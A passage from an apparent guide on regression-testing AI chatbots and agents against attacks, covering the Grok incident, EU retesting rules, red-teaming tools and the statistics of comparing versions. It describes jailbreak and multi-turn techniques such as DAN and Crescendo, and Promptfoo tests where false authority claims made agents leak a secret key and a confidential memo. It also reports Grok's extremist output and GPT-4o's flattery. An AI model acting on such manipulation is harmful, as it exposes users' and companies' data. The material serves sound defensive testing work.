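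In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" after a code update. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company updated code "upstream" of the chatbot at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, and the update unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions. The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even when the posts were extremist. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

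xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech quotes. This is the company's own account, and it had an interest in blaming a stray instruction rather than its model. Musk's explanation at the time was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a weakness of the model. The two explanations are compatible. A bad instruction does more damage if the model follows it without resistance.

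If xAI's account is right, testing the model alone on 6 July and 8 July would have given the same results, because the model had not changed. Testers would have needed to attack the whole system, with the instructions that reached the model, to see a difference. A rule that starts a test whenever someone edits the system prompt could also have missed the change to those instructions, because it arrived through other code. Comparing the final text sent to the model with the text from the last tested version would be safer.

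The choice of test cases would have mattered too. Grok might have passed a suite of jailbreaks typed by hostile users, because the problem came from Grok replying to extremist posts in their own tone. To catch it, xAI would have needed test conversations that included such posts and a judge that looked for extremist statements in Grok's replies.

### New tools, data sources and filters

A new tool can make an old attack more harmful. If the shop from the first section lets its chatbot issue refunds, a false claim of authority that used to produce only a promise the chatbot couldn't keep can now produce an actual refund. The stored attack still works as a test case, but its scoring rule now has to cover refunds as well as leaks.

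Tools and data sources also give attackers new points of entry. Google's injection attacks on Gemini were possible only because the model could read and send email. An attack suite written before the email tool was added would not include such attacks, so rerunning it would not reveal this vulnerability. When a team adds a tool, it needs to write new attacks as well as rerun the existing suite.

Data sources can change without a release. Zhou points out that updating the documents an application searches can change the model's behaviour even when nobody has altered the application's code. At the shop, a colleague might add a returns policy that mentions audits, or import customer records into a folder the chatbot can read. Zhou gives no measurements, but the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously.

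Filters check what goes into the model or comes out of it, and teams often loosen them after complaints about false alarms. Suppose attackers send 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses 900, and the filter blocks 90 of the remaining 100, so 10 attacks (1%) succeed. If a looser filter blocks only 70 of the 100, the attack success rate triples to 3%. A test of the model without its filter would still show a 90% refusal rate.

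Changing the model can also make an existing filter less effective. A filter tuned to one model's writing style may miss the same content when a new model writes it in a different style, or in a language the old model handled badly. A team that changes either the model or the filter should therefore test both together.

### Silent updates by the supplier

A silent update can combine several of these changes. The supplier may have trained the model further, compressed it or replaced a filter, while the customer sees the same product name. Examples include the two unannounced updates to gpt-3.5-turbo that Ma and colleagues described. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering, also reached users who had changed nothing themselves.

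The best measurements come from updates that suppliers announced. Google's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash showed that a new version can resist some injection attacks better and others worse. A customer who didn't know about such an update would have no reason to test for these changes.

Customers can avoid some unexpected changes by requesting a dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one. Otherwise they need to test on a schedule, because they have no event on their side to trigger a test. The interval limits how long a lasting regression can go unnoticed. A weekly run would catch most permanent changes but would probably have missed the 16-hour Grok incident, so an application whose output is public also needs someone watching that output live.

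### Can results from an earlier checkpoint carry over?

Developers often begin testing before the released version exists, as OpenAI did when it tested near-final checkpoints, a practice that a former employee criticised. How well the results apply to the release depends partly on whether the attack succeeded. If it worked on an earlier checkpoint, the developer should assume that it works on the release until a rerun shows otherwise. A failed attack is weaker evidence about the release, because any later change could have undone the defence.

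Testing a "near-final" model is not much reassurance by itself, because small changes can still alter how often it refuses. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 examples to break refusals. Kaya found that applying half the real rounding error left Llama-3.2-3B's scores on ordinary text almost unchanged but lowered its rate of complying with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. In that case the change was towards refusal, but a developer could not have known that without testing.

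To carry a result over, a developer should list every difference between the version tested and the version released, including precision, system prompt, tools and filters. It should then run the same attacks on both versions, with the same judge and number of tries, and show that any difference is too small to matter. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small test may miss one. Kaya required the plausible range for the change to lie within 5 points either way. In the test that supplied the start of Llama-3.2-3B's reply, the range based on an automated judge's labels was −3.0 to +3.0, which met the standard. The range based on Kaya's own labels, which covered fewer replies, was −9.1 to +10.7, which is compatible with either no change or a serious loss of safety.

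The comparison must also cover the kinds of attack the claim is about. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B met the standard on this test, but its compliance fell by about 10 points on ordinary jailbreaks. A developer who had run only the first test would have wrongly concluded that the two versions behaved alike.

Some tests, such as long studies with biology experts, are too slow to repeat for every version. Carrying those results over is reasonable if the comparison finds no meaningful change and nobody has added relevant knowledge or tools. The released version still needs some fresh adaptive search, because attacks developed against the old version may miss weaknesses that only the new one has.

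### What official texts require

As of December 2026, the EU's main binding rules on retesting the most capable models are in the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but it does not list which changes call for a new test.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, gives more detail. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

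Providers that sign the Code commit to light evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They must justify the points they choose, but they need not test every checkpoint. A point might depend on time, computing power used in training, stage of development, or which tools and users have access to the model.

Signatories to the Code also commit to a full risk assessment before release, and to another if they have reason to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, and new ways of using the model. If the provider deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, signatories update their report to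 the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Much depends on how "materially" is interpreted. Quantisation, new system prompts and looser filters are not among the examples, but they would count if they undermined the safety case. The provider decides whether they do, and often cannot tell without testing. The light evaluations could supply the evidence if they include attacks on safeguards and run on the version that users will get.

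The Code also contains a formal way to rely on earlier work. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if three conditions hold:

- It foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

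A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluation for that risk. These conditions suit claims about dangerous capabilities better than claims about refusals. Kadadekar's copies, which kept their quality but refused far less often, could meet the benchmark condition if the benchmarks measured only capability, and a provider that had not tested refusals would not know of any difference.

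The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluation methods in a full assessment, much longer than o3's testers reportedly had in 2025.

The obligations for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

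None of this requires the shop to retest its chatbot, because the chapter covers model providers, not applications built on their models. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk applications to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to a Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 edition recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly while they operate, but it does not set a fixed interval.

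OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, also offers advice rather than rules. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers applications and agents as well as models, so it is more useful to the shop than the EU chapter. It also emphasises reproducible findings, which a team needs to repeat an attack after the next change.

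## How is an attack suite built and run with open-source tools?

An attack suite needs software to send the attacks, score the responses and act on the results. Free tools supply most of that software, but each team still has to decide which failures should stop a release.

### The parts of a pipeline

The **case store** holds the attacks. For the shop's audit request, a useful entry contains the exact message, the customer account the tester used, the invented order and the scoring rule. The entry should also say who found the attack and how the shop fixed it, so that someone who sees the case fail two years later knows why it matters.

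An **attack generator** writes new attacks from a description of the goal. A **transformer** rewrites existing ones, for example by translating, paraphrasing or encoding them. Ten transformations turn 40 stored attacks into 400, which tests new wordings with little effort but multiplies the compute needed for every run.

The **connector** sends each attack to the system under test and collects the response. It can attach to the bare model or to the whole application, and the Grok incident showed why that choice matters. If the application can change data, the connector also has to reset that data between tests, or one successful attack will change the conditions for the next. *GreyZone*, which runs attacks against ten open-source agent applications, restores a snapshot of an online store's data between runs. For an email agent, it replaces Gmail with an emulator.

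The **judge** scores the response. When the target can take actions, the judge should check what the target did as well as what it wrote, since a chatbot can announce a refund it never issued. *GreyZone* therefore checks outgoing email for real customer data and the store's records for new refunds.

The **results database** stores every message, response and verdict, along with the versions of the model, system prompt, tools, filters and judge. It should record errors separately from passes and failures. If the application times out, the attack may never have reached the model, so counting the timeout as a pass would inflate the pass rate whenever the application was down.

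A **release gate** then compares the results with the team's rules. In **human triage**, someone reads the flagged responses and decides which failures are real. Finally, **promotion** moves confirmed new attacks into the case store, so the next run includes them.

### garak: probes and detectors

The attack suite in version 0.18.0 of NVIDIA's garak has more than 190 probes, according to its project page. A probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a detector checks each response for that failure. "Buffs" transform the prompts. In garak, a connector is called a "generator". By default, garak runs every active probe against the target, sends each prompt five times, and uses each probe's recommended detectors.

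One well-known family of jailbreaks asks the model to play DAN, a character with no restrictions, and to label the character's replies. A garak detector for these jailbreaks searches the response for the label "[DAN]". This check uses almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but it misses harmful answers that lack the label.

The project grades some of its detectors against responses with known labels. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines precision as the share of flagged responses that are real failures, and recall as the share of real failures that the detector flags. It combines them in a single score:

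F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector flags 50 responses, of which 40 are real failures, and misses another 40. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is 0.62. garak rates any score above 0.6 and up to 0.8 as "good", so a detector can be rated "good" while missing half of the failures. Many teams would want to check recall separately before relying on a detector to block releases. Some detectors have no rating.

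garak writes a full report of each run and a separate "hit log" of successful attacks. garak's *Reporting* explains that it also calculates hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a prompt succeeds. If every prompt succeeds once in five tries, the ordinary success rate is 20% but hit@5 is 100%. Reporting both avoids some of the confusion about tries per goal that Chouldechova and colleagues described.

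garak also reports a Z-score, which is less suitable for regression testing. It measures how many standard deviations the target is above or below the average of a set of recently tested models. This helps a buyer choose between models, but the Z-score can change when garak's maintainers update the comparison set, even if the target has not changed. A team comparing two versions of its own application is better off using the absolute rates and keeping the garak version fixed, because a new release may also change the probes or detectors.

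Most of this is static replay, but garak can also search for new attacks. The paper that introduced the tool, *garak* (2024), describes a module that generates attacks and learns from successful ones. The tool's current version also includes adaptive probes such as TAP, one of the methods Google used against Gemini.

Red Hat has bought Chatterbox Labs, the company that tested Amazon's models, and uses garak inside a larger pipeline. A single request makes the pipeline generate the attack data, run the jailbreaks and test the filters. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a configuration that names the target, which may be a model with or without its filters, and a separate model to act as judge. Red Hat sells this system and presents it as easy to use, but gives no figures for how many weaknesses it finds.

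### PyRIT: scripted conversations

Microsoft's PyRIT is a framework for writing attacks in Python. It suits a security team that wants to build its own suite and is particularly useful for attacks that take several messages.

These multi-turn attacks are a form of adaptive search. The team gives an attacker model a goal, such as obtaining another customer's order. After each reply, a judge model determines whether the attack has succeeded and whether the conversation should continue, up to a set limit. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists the ready-made strategies, including TAP and Crescendo. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden request.

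PyRIT's "converters" transform messages, for example by translating them. Its "scorers" can give a true-or-false verdict, a rank from 1 to 5 or a number between 0 and 1 (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*). To turn ranks into a success rate, the team has to pick a cut-off. If it counts ranks of 4 and above as successes in one run and 3 and above in the next, the rate can rise even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

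PyRIT saves every prompt and score in an SQL database, so the team has a results store from the start. However, *AuditKIT* (2026), a paper on a competing evaluation tool, notes that PyRIT does not give each run a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the exact configuration. The shop would therefore have to save its system prompt, model version and judge instructions alongside the scores.

*AMT-X* (2026) criticises both PyRIT and garak for relying on a single generic judge. This criticism is fair for the default settings, but PyRIT lets users rewrite the judge's instructions and evaluate the judge itself.

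### Promptfoo: plugins, strategies and retries

Promptfoo tests applications as well as models, and teams commonly run it as part of their software build. A plugin generates attacks aimed at one kind of weakness, such as access to another user's records. A strategy sets how those attacks are delivered, for instance as encoded text or over several messages. A grader, itself a language model, scores the responses. The team lists the plugins and strategies it wants in a configuration file.

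*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security company NVISO, describes a complete run against a deliberately weak chatbot that could look up the weather, retrieve internal documents and send email. A test user was allowed only the weather tool, but the model just received a note about each user's permissions, and no code enforced them. NVISO used three plugins that try to get around access rules, and Promptfoo reported a pass rate of 93.33%. A manual review found one successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%.

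These percentages imply that the run had only 15 cases, with 14 passes before the review and 13 after it. The grader had missed one of two real failures. With a strategy that repeatedly refines each attack, the pass rate fell to 73.3%, or 11 of 15. The refined attacks succeeded twice as often, but the difference is only two cases.

Promptfoo also has a mode for rerunning earlier failures. As Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes it, the tool takes three steps:

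1. It generates new cases for each plugin.
2. It finds cases that previously failed against a target with the same label, merges them with the new ones and removes duplicates.
3. It keeps a set number of the most relevant cases. In the documentation's example, five new cases and any number of old failures become a final set of five.

This is a convenient way to start regression testing, but it cannot replace a fixed case store. The limit can exclude an old failure, and the mix of cases changes between runs, so their success rates are not comparable. According to the documentation, the history is kept in a local database, so a build server that starts from a clean machine each time would have no past failures to retry unless the team saved that database elsewhere.

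*AuditKIT* notes that Promptfoo caches individual responses and reuses them, which saves money when a developer is adjusting a scoring rule. In a regression test, however, a reused response would come from the old version of the chatbot and could hide an unannounced update by the supplier. The shop should make sure its regression runs request fresh responses.

*GreyZone* reports two more demanding tests, in which Promptfoo used Crescendo and a program independently checked the outcomes. In the first, Promptfoo posed as a colleague messaging a coding agent and tried to get it to reveal a secret access key. The agent refused to reveal the key through all ten messages, but it did agree to run a harmless-looking connection test. Promptfoo then used the resulting error as an excuse to ask for the full request, which would have contained the key.

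In the second test, a private agent held a confidential memo. Promptfoo, playing an ordinary employee, could talk only to a different agent in a group chat. That agent refused three times. In the fourth message, Promptfoo claimed that a project lead had approved the request, and the agent accepted this without checking. The fifth message told the agent how to contact the private agent, and it then posted all three protected facts in the group. The same false claim of authority also worked on the shop's chatbot. Here, a suite that sent only the first message would have recorded a pass. Each test was run only once, so neither gives a success rate.

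Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). A customer who uses it to test an OpenAI model therefore relies on a tool owned by the model's supplier. The code remains open under the MIT licence, so outsiders can inspect the attacks and scoring rules. A team could also rerun a sample of attacks with another tool's judge.

### Inspect and AgentDojo

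Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for all kinds of evaluations, including capability tests. An Inspect task has three main parts: a dataset of samples, a "solver" that obtains the model's answer, and a "scorer" that marks it. To test the audit weakness, the shop would put the request and the invented order number in a sample, have the solver send the request to the chatbot, and have the scorer search the reply for the number. The shop would have to reverse the score, because finding the expected text ordinarily means a right answer but here means a leak.

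Inspect is not primarily an attack generator, so the shop would need to write or import its attacks. It could then use Inspect to check both that the chatbot refuses the audit request and that it still helps customers with their own orders.

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, tests prompt injection against agents that use tools. It gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated environment and places an attacker's instructions in content that the agent's tools return. It then scores whether the agent completed the user's task separately from whether the attacker achieved their goal, because an agent that did nothing would look perfectly secure on the second score alone.

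*GreyZone* argues that environments built for a benchmark, including AgentDojo's, can leave out the permissions and workflows that determine whether an attack works in a real product. AgentDojo is therefore better for comparing defences than for approving a particular application. Its latest release was in October 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its attacks.

The table summarises the five tools. Apart from garak's, the versions and dates come from Agent Security Index's check on 9 November 2026.

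| Tool | Version | Licence | How it builds an attack | How it scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 0.18.0 | Apache 2.0 | Probes send mostly stored prompts, with some adaptive search | Detectors, mostly fixed rules |
| PyRIT | 1.1.0 (September 2026) | MIT | Scripts, converters and an attacker model | True-or-false or numerical scorers |
| Promptfoo | 0.125.1 (October 2026) | MIT | Plugins write attacks and strategies deliver them | A language model as grader |
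| Inspect | 0.3.288 (November 2026) | MIT | The team supplies a dataset and a solver | Any scorer the team chooses |
| AgentDojo | 0.1.35 (October 2025) | MIT | Instructions hidden in tool results | Separate checks of the user's task and the attacker's goal |

### How much do scanners disagree?

Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners against the same four models in 2024. Besides garak and PyRIT, they used Giskard, from a company of the same name, and Meta's CyberSecEval. The models are long out of date, but the spread of results is still instructive. The table shows the success rate that each scanner reported for its own jailbreaks:

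| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |

GPT-4o's attack success rate ranges from 8% to 55%, depending on the scanner. Llama 3 had the lowest rate of any model in three scanners, while GPT-4o had the lowest in Giskard. Each scanner used its own attacks and its own judge, so the table cannot show which caused the differences. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks succeeded in 45% of tests on GPT-4o, five times the rate of its single-message jailbreaks, but it ran only 20 multi-turn attacks.

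To check the judges, Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand. In the worst case, garak's detectors misclassified 37%. Some mistakes were simple. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a response in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another looked for a label followed by a colon and missed the same label without one. The judges based on language models were more reliable but also made mistakes. One identified harmful information in a response but classified the response as safe because it also included a refusal.

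A later experiment, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), isolated the effect of the judge. It ran garak 0.13.2 against three models and scored the same responses twice, first with garak's default detectors and then with a language model. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In one category, which tests whether a model will support false claims, they differed on 97%.

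Erez and colleagues then used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. In the disputed categories, the default detectors agreed with it on 72% of responses and the language-model judge on 89%. This comparison partly measures whether two language models label responses similarly, so it may overstate the judge's accuracy. GPT-5.2 matched a human reader's labels on 93% of 200 responses, which supports its use as the reference. However, the reader was one of the researchers, and labels from an outside group would have been stronger evidence.

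The fixed rules remained the better choice in four of the 22 categories. For attacks that try to make a model reproduce memorised text, they agreed with the reference on 88% of responses, against 79% for the language-model judge. For requests to write malicious software, they agreed on only 21%, against 95% for the judge. A team can therefore choose to replace only the weak detectors. Replacing the few worst raised overall accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of them raised accuracy to 89.3% but added $5.25.

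A consistently harsh or lenient judge can still be useful for regression testing, because much of its error will be the same for the old and new versions of a model and will cancel out when their scores are compared. The error may not cancel out if the new version words its responses differently. For example, if an update replaces "I cannot help with that" with a polite offer of alternatives, a detector that searches for stock refusals may count many of the new refusals as successful attacks. A team should read a sample of responses from both versions before accepting such a change in the score.

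### A worked example with illustrative costs

Suppose the shop runs three tiers of tests. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A call to the chatbot or the attacker model costs 1 cent, and a verdict from a language-model judge costs 0.5 cents. These prices are slightly above the rates in Erez and colleagues' scan. They put the cost of collecting up to 1,800 responses at just under $15 and of judging them at $5.25, or roughly 0.8 and 0.3 cents per response.

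| | Each code change | Every night | Before a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Static replay | Static replay | Adaptive search |
| Cases or goals | 40 cases | 400 cases | 50 goals |
| Repetitions | 3 | 5 | 4 searches per goal |
| Attempts | 120 | 2,000 | 200 conversations of up to 10 messages |
| Calls to the chatbot | 120 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Calls to the attacker | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Calls to the judge | 30 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
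| Estimated cost | $1.35 | $25 | $50 |

The smallest tier contains the attacks that would do the most damage, including the audit request. A program checks 30 of its 40 cases at no extra cost by looking for an invented order number or an unauthorised refund, and the language-model judge checks the other ten. Developers can run these tests many times a day without waiting long for the results.

The nightly tier adds translations, paraphrases and less serious attacks. It runs even when the shop has changed nothing, so it can catch an unannounced update by the supplier. The language-model judge scores half of its cases. The search before a release gives an attacker model 50 goals, such as obtaining a stranger's address, and lets it adapt to the chatbot's replies. The cost estimate for this search uses a rough maximum number of calls, as many searches will succeed early and need fewer. But long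 conversations can cost more per call, because each call usually includes the earlier messages.

Repeating a test mainly helps catch attacks that work fairly often. If the audit request starts to succeed half the time, three tries have an 88% chance of exposing it and five tries have a 97% chance. If it succeeds once in a hundred tries, the chances are only 3% and 5%. Running more cases from the same group of attacks and setting proper statistical thresholds can make such small changes easier to detect.

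In a month with 200 code changes, 30 nightly runs and two releases, the calls cost $1,120. Human review could easily cost more. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, each nightly run produces about ten false alarms. Reading those and a couple of real failures, at five minutes each, takes an hour a day. The two release searches might add ten hours a month, bringing the total to 40 hours. At $80 an hour, that is $3,200, nearly three times the cost of the calls. A more accurate judge may therefore save money even if each verdict costs more.

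Teams can also cut costs by limiting how many test cases the attack generator produces. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* mention a setting that caps the number for each strategy. Without a cap, adding five translations and five encodings of every case could multiply the nightly bill.

### When a failed case blocks a release

Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026) recommends turning each confirmed attack into a labelled case with its own scorer, and blocking a code change if a safety-critical case regresses. Braintrust sells evaluation software, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the rule is sensible for failures that a program can check reliably.

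Suppose a developer edits the shop's system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier. The small suite starts automatically, and the chatbot reveals the invented order in two of three attempts at the audit request. Under the shop's rule, a single disclosure is enough to fail the gate, so the developer can't merge the edit. A reviewer confirms that the order number appears in the saved responses. The developer then reruns the case without the edit to see whether the edit caused the leak.

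The best fix may be to have the order-lookup tool's code, rather than the prompt, check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. NVISO's chatbot was vulnerable because it left that decision to the model. With the check in place, rewording the audit request cannot get other customers' orders through that tool. The shop should still keep the test case in case a later change removes the check.

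The gate should treat verdicts from a language model more cautiously, because developers would soon ignore the gate if ten false alarms a night each blocked a release. When the model flags a failure, the shop could hold the release until a person has read the response, and block it only if that person confirms the failure. The gate should also stop a release when too many tests end in errors, because an incomplete run cannot show that the defences held.

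Sometimes a team has good reason to release despite a failure. The release may repair a more serious fault, or the live version may already have the same weakness, in which case blocking the new one protects nobody. The tools do not settle who may make that decision. For the shop, a sensible policy would have these rules:

- The developer who made the change cannot approve the exception. The person responsible for security does, and the owner of the product also signs.
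- They record the reason, a temporary protection and a date on which the exception expires.
- Nobody may override a confirmed route to real customers' data that the release would newly open.
- The case stays in the suite and continues to fail visibly until the team fixes the weakness.

Changes to the suite should need the same approval as an exception, because deleting a test or loosening its scoring rule can also let a failing model through the gate.

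A gate checks only the changes that pass through it. If the supplier updates the model, the nightly run can show that the audit request works again, but by then the weakness is already in the deployed system. The shop needs a way to respond quickly, such as switching back to a dated version of the model or turning off order lookups until it has a fix.

### Adding and retiring cases

To turn a finding from a campaign or an adaptive search into a useful test case, the team first repeats the attack from a clean starting state to check that it did not depend on leftovers from an earlier test. It then removes unnecessary text, replaces any real personal data with invented records, and writes a scoring rule for the harm that occurred. Testing that rule on a few known successes and refusals can expose mistakes like the missing colon. The team should also add a similar but legitimate request, such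 as a customer asking about their own order, so that a chatbot cannot pass by refusing everyone.

Multi-turn attacks are harder to store. In the test with the confidential memo, Promptfoo's fifth message responded to a problem the agent had mentioned in its fourth reply. If a new version replies differently, the stored fifth message may make no sense, and a pass would then be little evidence that the defence works. The team should save the complete conversation for replay, and also give the adaptive attacker the goal and tactic so that it can attempt a new conversation.

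Teams should not add every successful attack to the suite, because fifty paraphrases of the audit request would make the success rate mostly a measure of that one weakness. The shop could keep a few varied examples in the nightly suite, put the most reliable one in the small suite and archive the rest.

A long run of passes is a poor reason to delete a case, because the case is there to catch a weakness that comes back. At the prices above, running a case five times a night with a program as judge costs about $18 a year. If the shop needs to save time, it can move a case that keeps passing from the small suite to the nightly one.

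Better reasons to retire a case are that the shop has removed the feature it attacks, that another case tests the same thing more reliably, or that a policy change has made the behaviour acceptable. Erez and colleagues add that when both kinds of judge often disagree with the reference, the definition of success may be unclear, and the team should rewrite or remove the case. The shop should archive retired cases with the reason and the date, so that it can restore the refund attacks if it brings refunds back. It should also recalculate the previous run's success rate without the retired cases, since removing several that the chatbot usually fails would otherwise make the chatbot appear to have improved.

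## How can a team tell a real regression from noise?

Suppose the shop runs 500 stored attacks against its chatbot before and after a model update. Ten attacks succeed against the old version and 20 against the new one. The attack success rate has risen from 2% to 4%, but the rate might also have changed if the shop had tested the old version twice. So the shop needs to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed.

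### Why results change when the model has not

As Larsen's results showed, the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even at temperature zero. One cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, using the identical command. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions. With different hardware or serving software, it changed on 2.4–2.8%. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 percentage points. If attacks behave like those questions, six or seven of the shop's 500 results would change on a rerun of the same chatbot.

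The judge also adds variation. Larsen looked at requests that had drawn five word-for-word identical responses from a model. The judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 9 of 154 such requests for one model, but on only 1 of 643 for another.

A new version of the judge can cause a larger problem, because it may shift many verdicts in the same direction. Larsen scored the same responses with two judges, which agreed on 89.1% of them. A team should keep the judge's version and instructions fixed. If it has to change them, it can use the new judge to rescore the saved responses from the old version of the model. At the shop's prices, rescoring 500 responses costs $2.50.

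Test conditions can also change scores. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would take more resources or power than a task required. With reasoning on, the model behaved almost exactly like one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often than that model. A team that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could miss a serious regression.

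The simplest way to measure all this noise is to test one version against itself. Kaplan did this for 40 configurations, and the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. In two of the 40, the difference looked statistically significant, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% level. The judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability, so asking more questions would have improved precision more than using a more consistent judge. However, more questions reduce only random error and do not correct for a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

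### Ten failures against twenty

The usual test for two independent samples divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

*z* = (0.04 − 0.02) / √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 1.85

This gives a p-value of about 0.06. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 6% of the time. That is above the common 5% cutoff, so the shop has not shown a regression.

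But the samples are not independent, because the shop sent the same 500 attacks to both versions. It can compare the results attack by attack:

| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version resists** | 475 | 15 |
| **Old version fails** | 5 | 5 |

McNemar's test uses only the 20 attacks whose result changed. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 2.1%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives

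*p* = 2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2^20 ≈ 0.04

where C(20,*k*) is the number of ways to get *k* heads in 20 tosses. Kübler and colleagues recommend the one-sided version, which gives 0.02 here, because they want to detect only deterioration. That is reasonable if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

Pairing helps because attacks differ in strength. A few defeat almost every version and most defeat none. With independent samples, the new version might simply have faced stronger attacks, and the test has to allow for that. Here both versions faced the same ones. How much pairing helps depends on the overlap between the two sets of failures, as these three cases with identical totals show:

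| Newly failing | Newly passing | Failing in both versions | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

A team that saves only the two success rates cannot tell these cases apart. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends comparing models question by question.

The gap between 0.06 and 0.04 is too small to justify a release decision by itself. The shop would do better to rerun the 20 changed attacks several times on both versions and count only the new results. It picked these attacks because they had changed, so some will probably change back. Kaplan saw a similar effect after using a preliminary run to choose which behaviours to study. A drop of about 18 points in that run shrank to 12 with newly written questions.

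McNemar's test also assumes that the attacks are independent. If 12 of the 15 new failures are paraphrases of the audit request, the shop has probably found one weakness, and the p-value overstates the evidence. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question but treated each question as a single unit of analysis. Repeated runs of one attack need the same treatment. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that accounting for repeats can more than triple the standard error. With a threefold increase, 500 attempts provide only about as much information as 55 independent ones.

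Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping test cases whose results never change. In one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same result in ten slightly randomised runs, and removing them hid few of the changes that mattered. This works better for frequent comparisons of compressed models than for an attack suite, which keeps long-passing cases to catch weaknesses that return.

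### What a clean result can rule out

If no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the "rule of three": when *n* independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact version, which finds the rate *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

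(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

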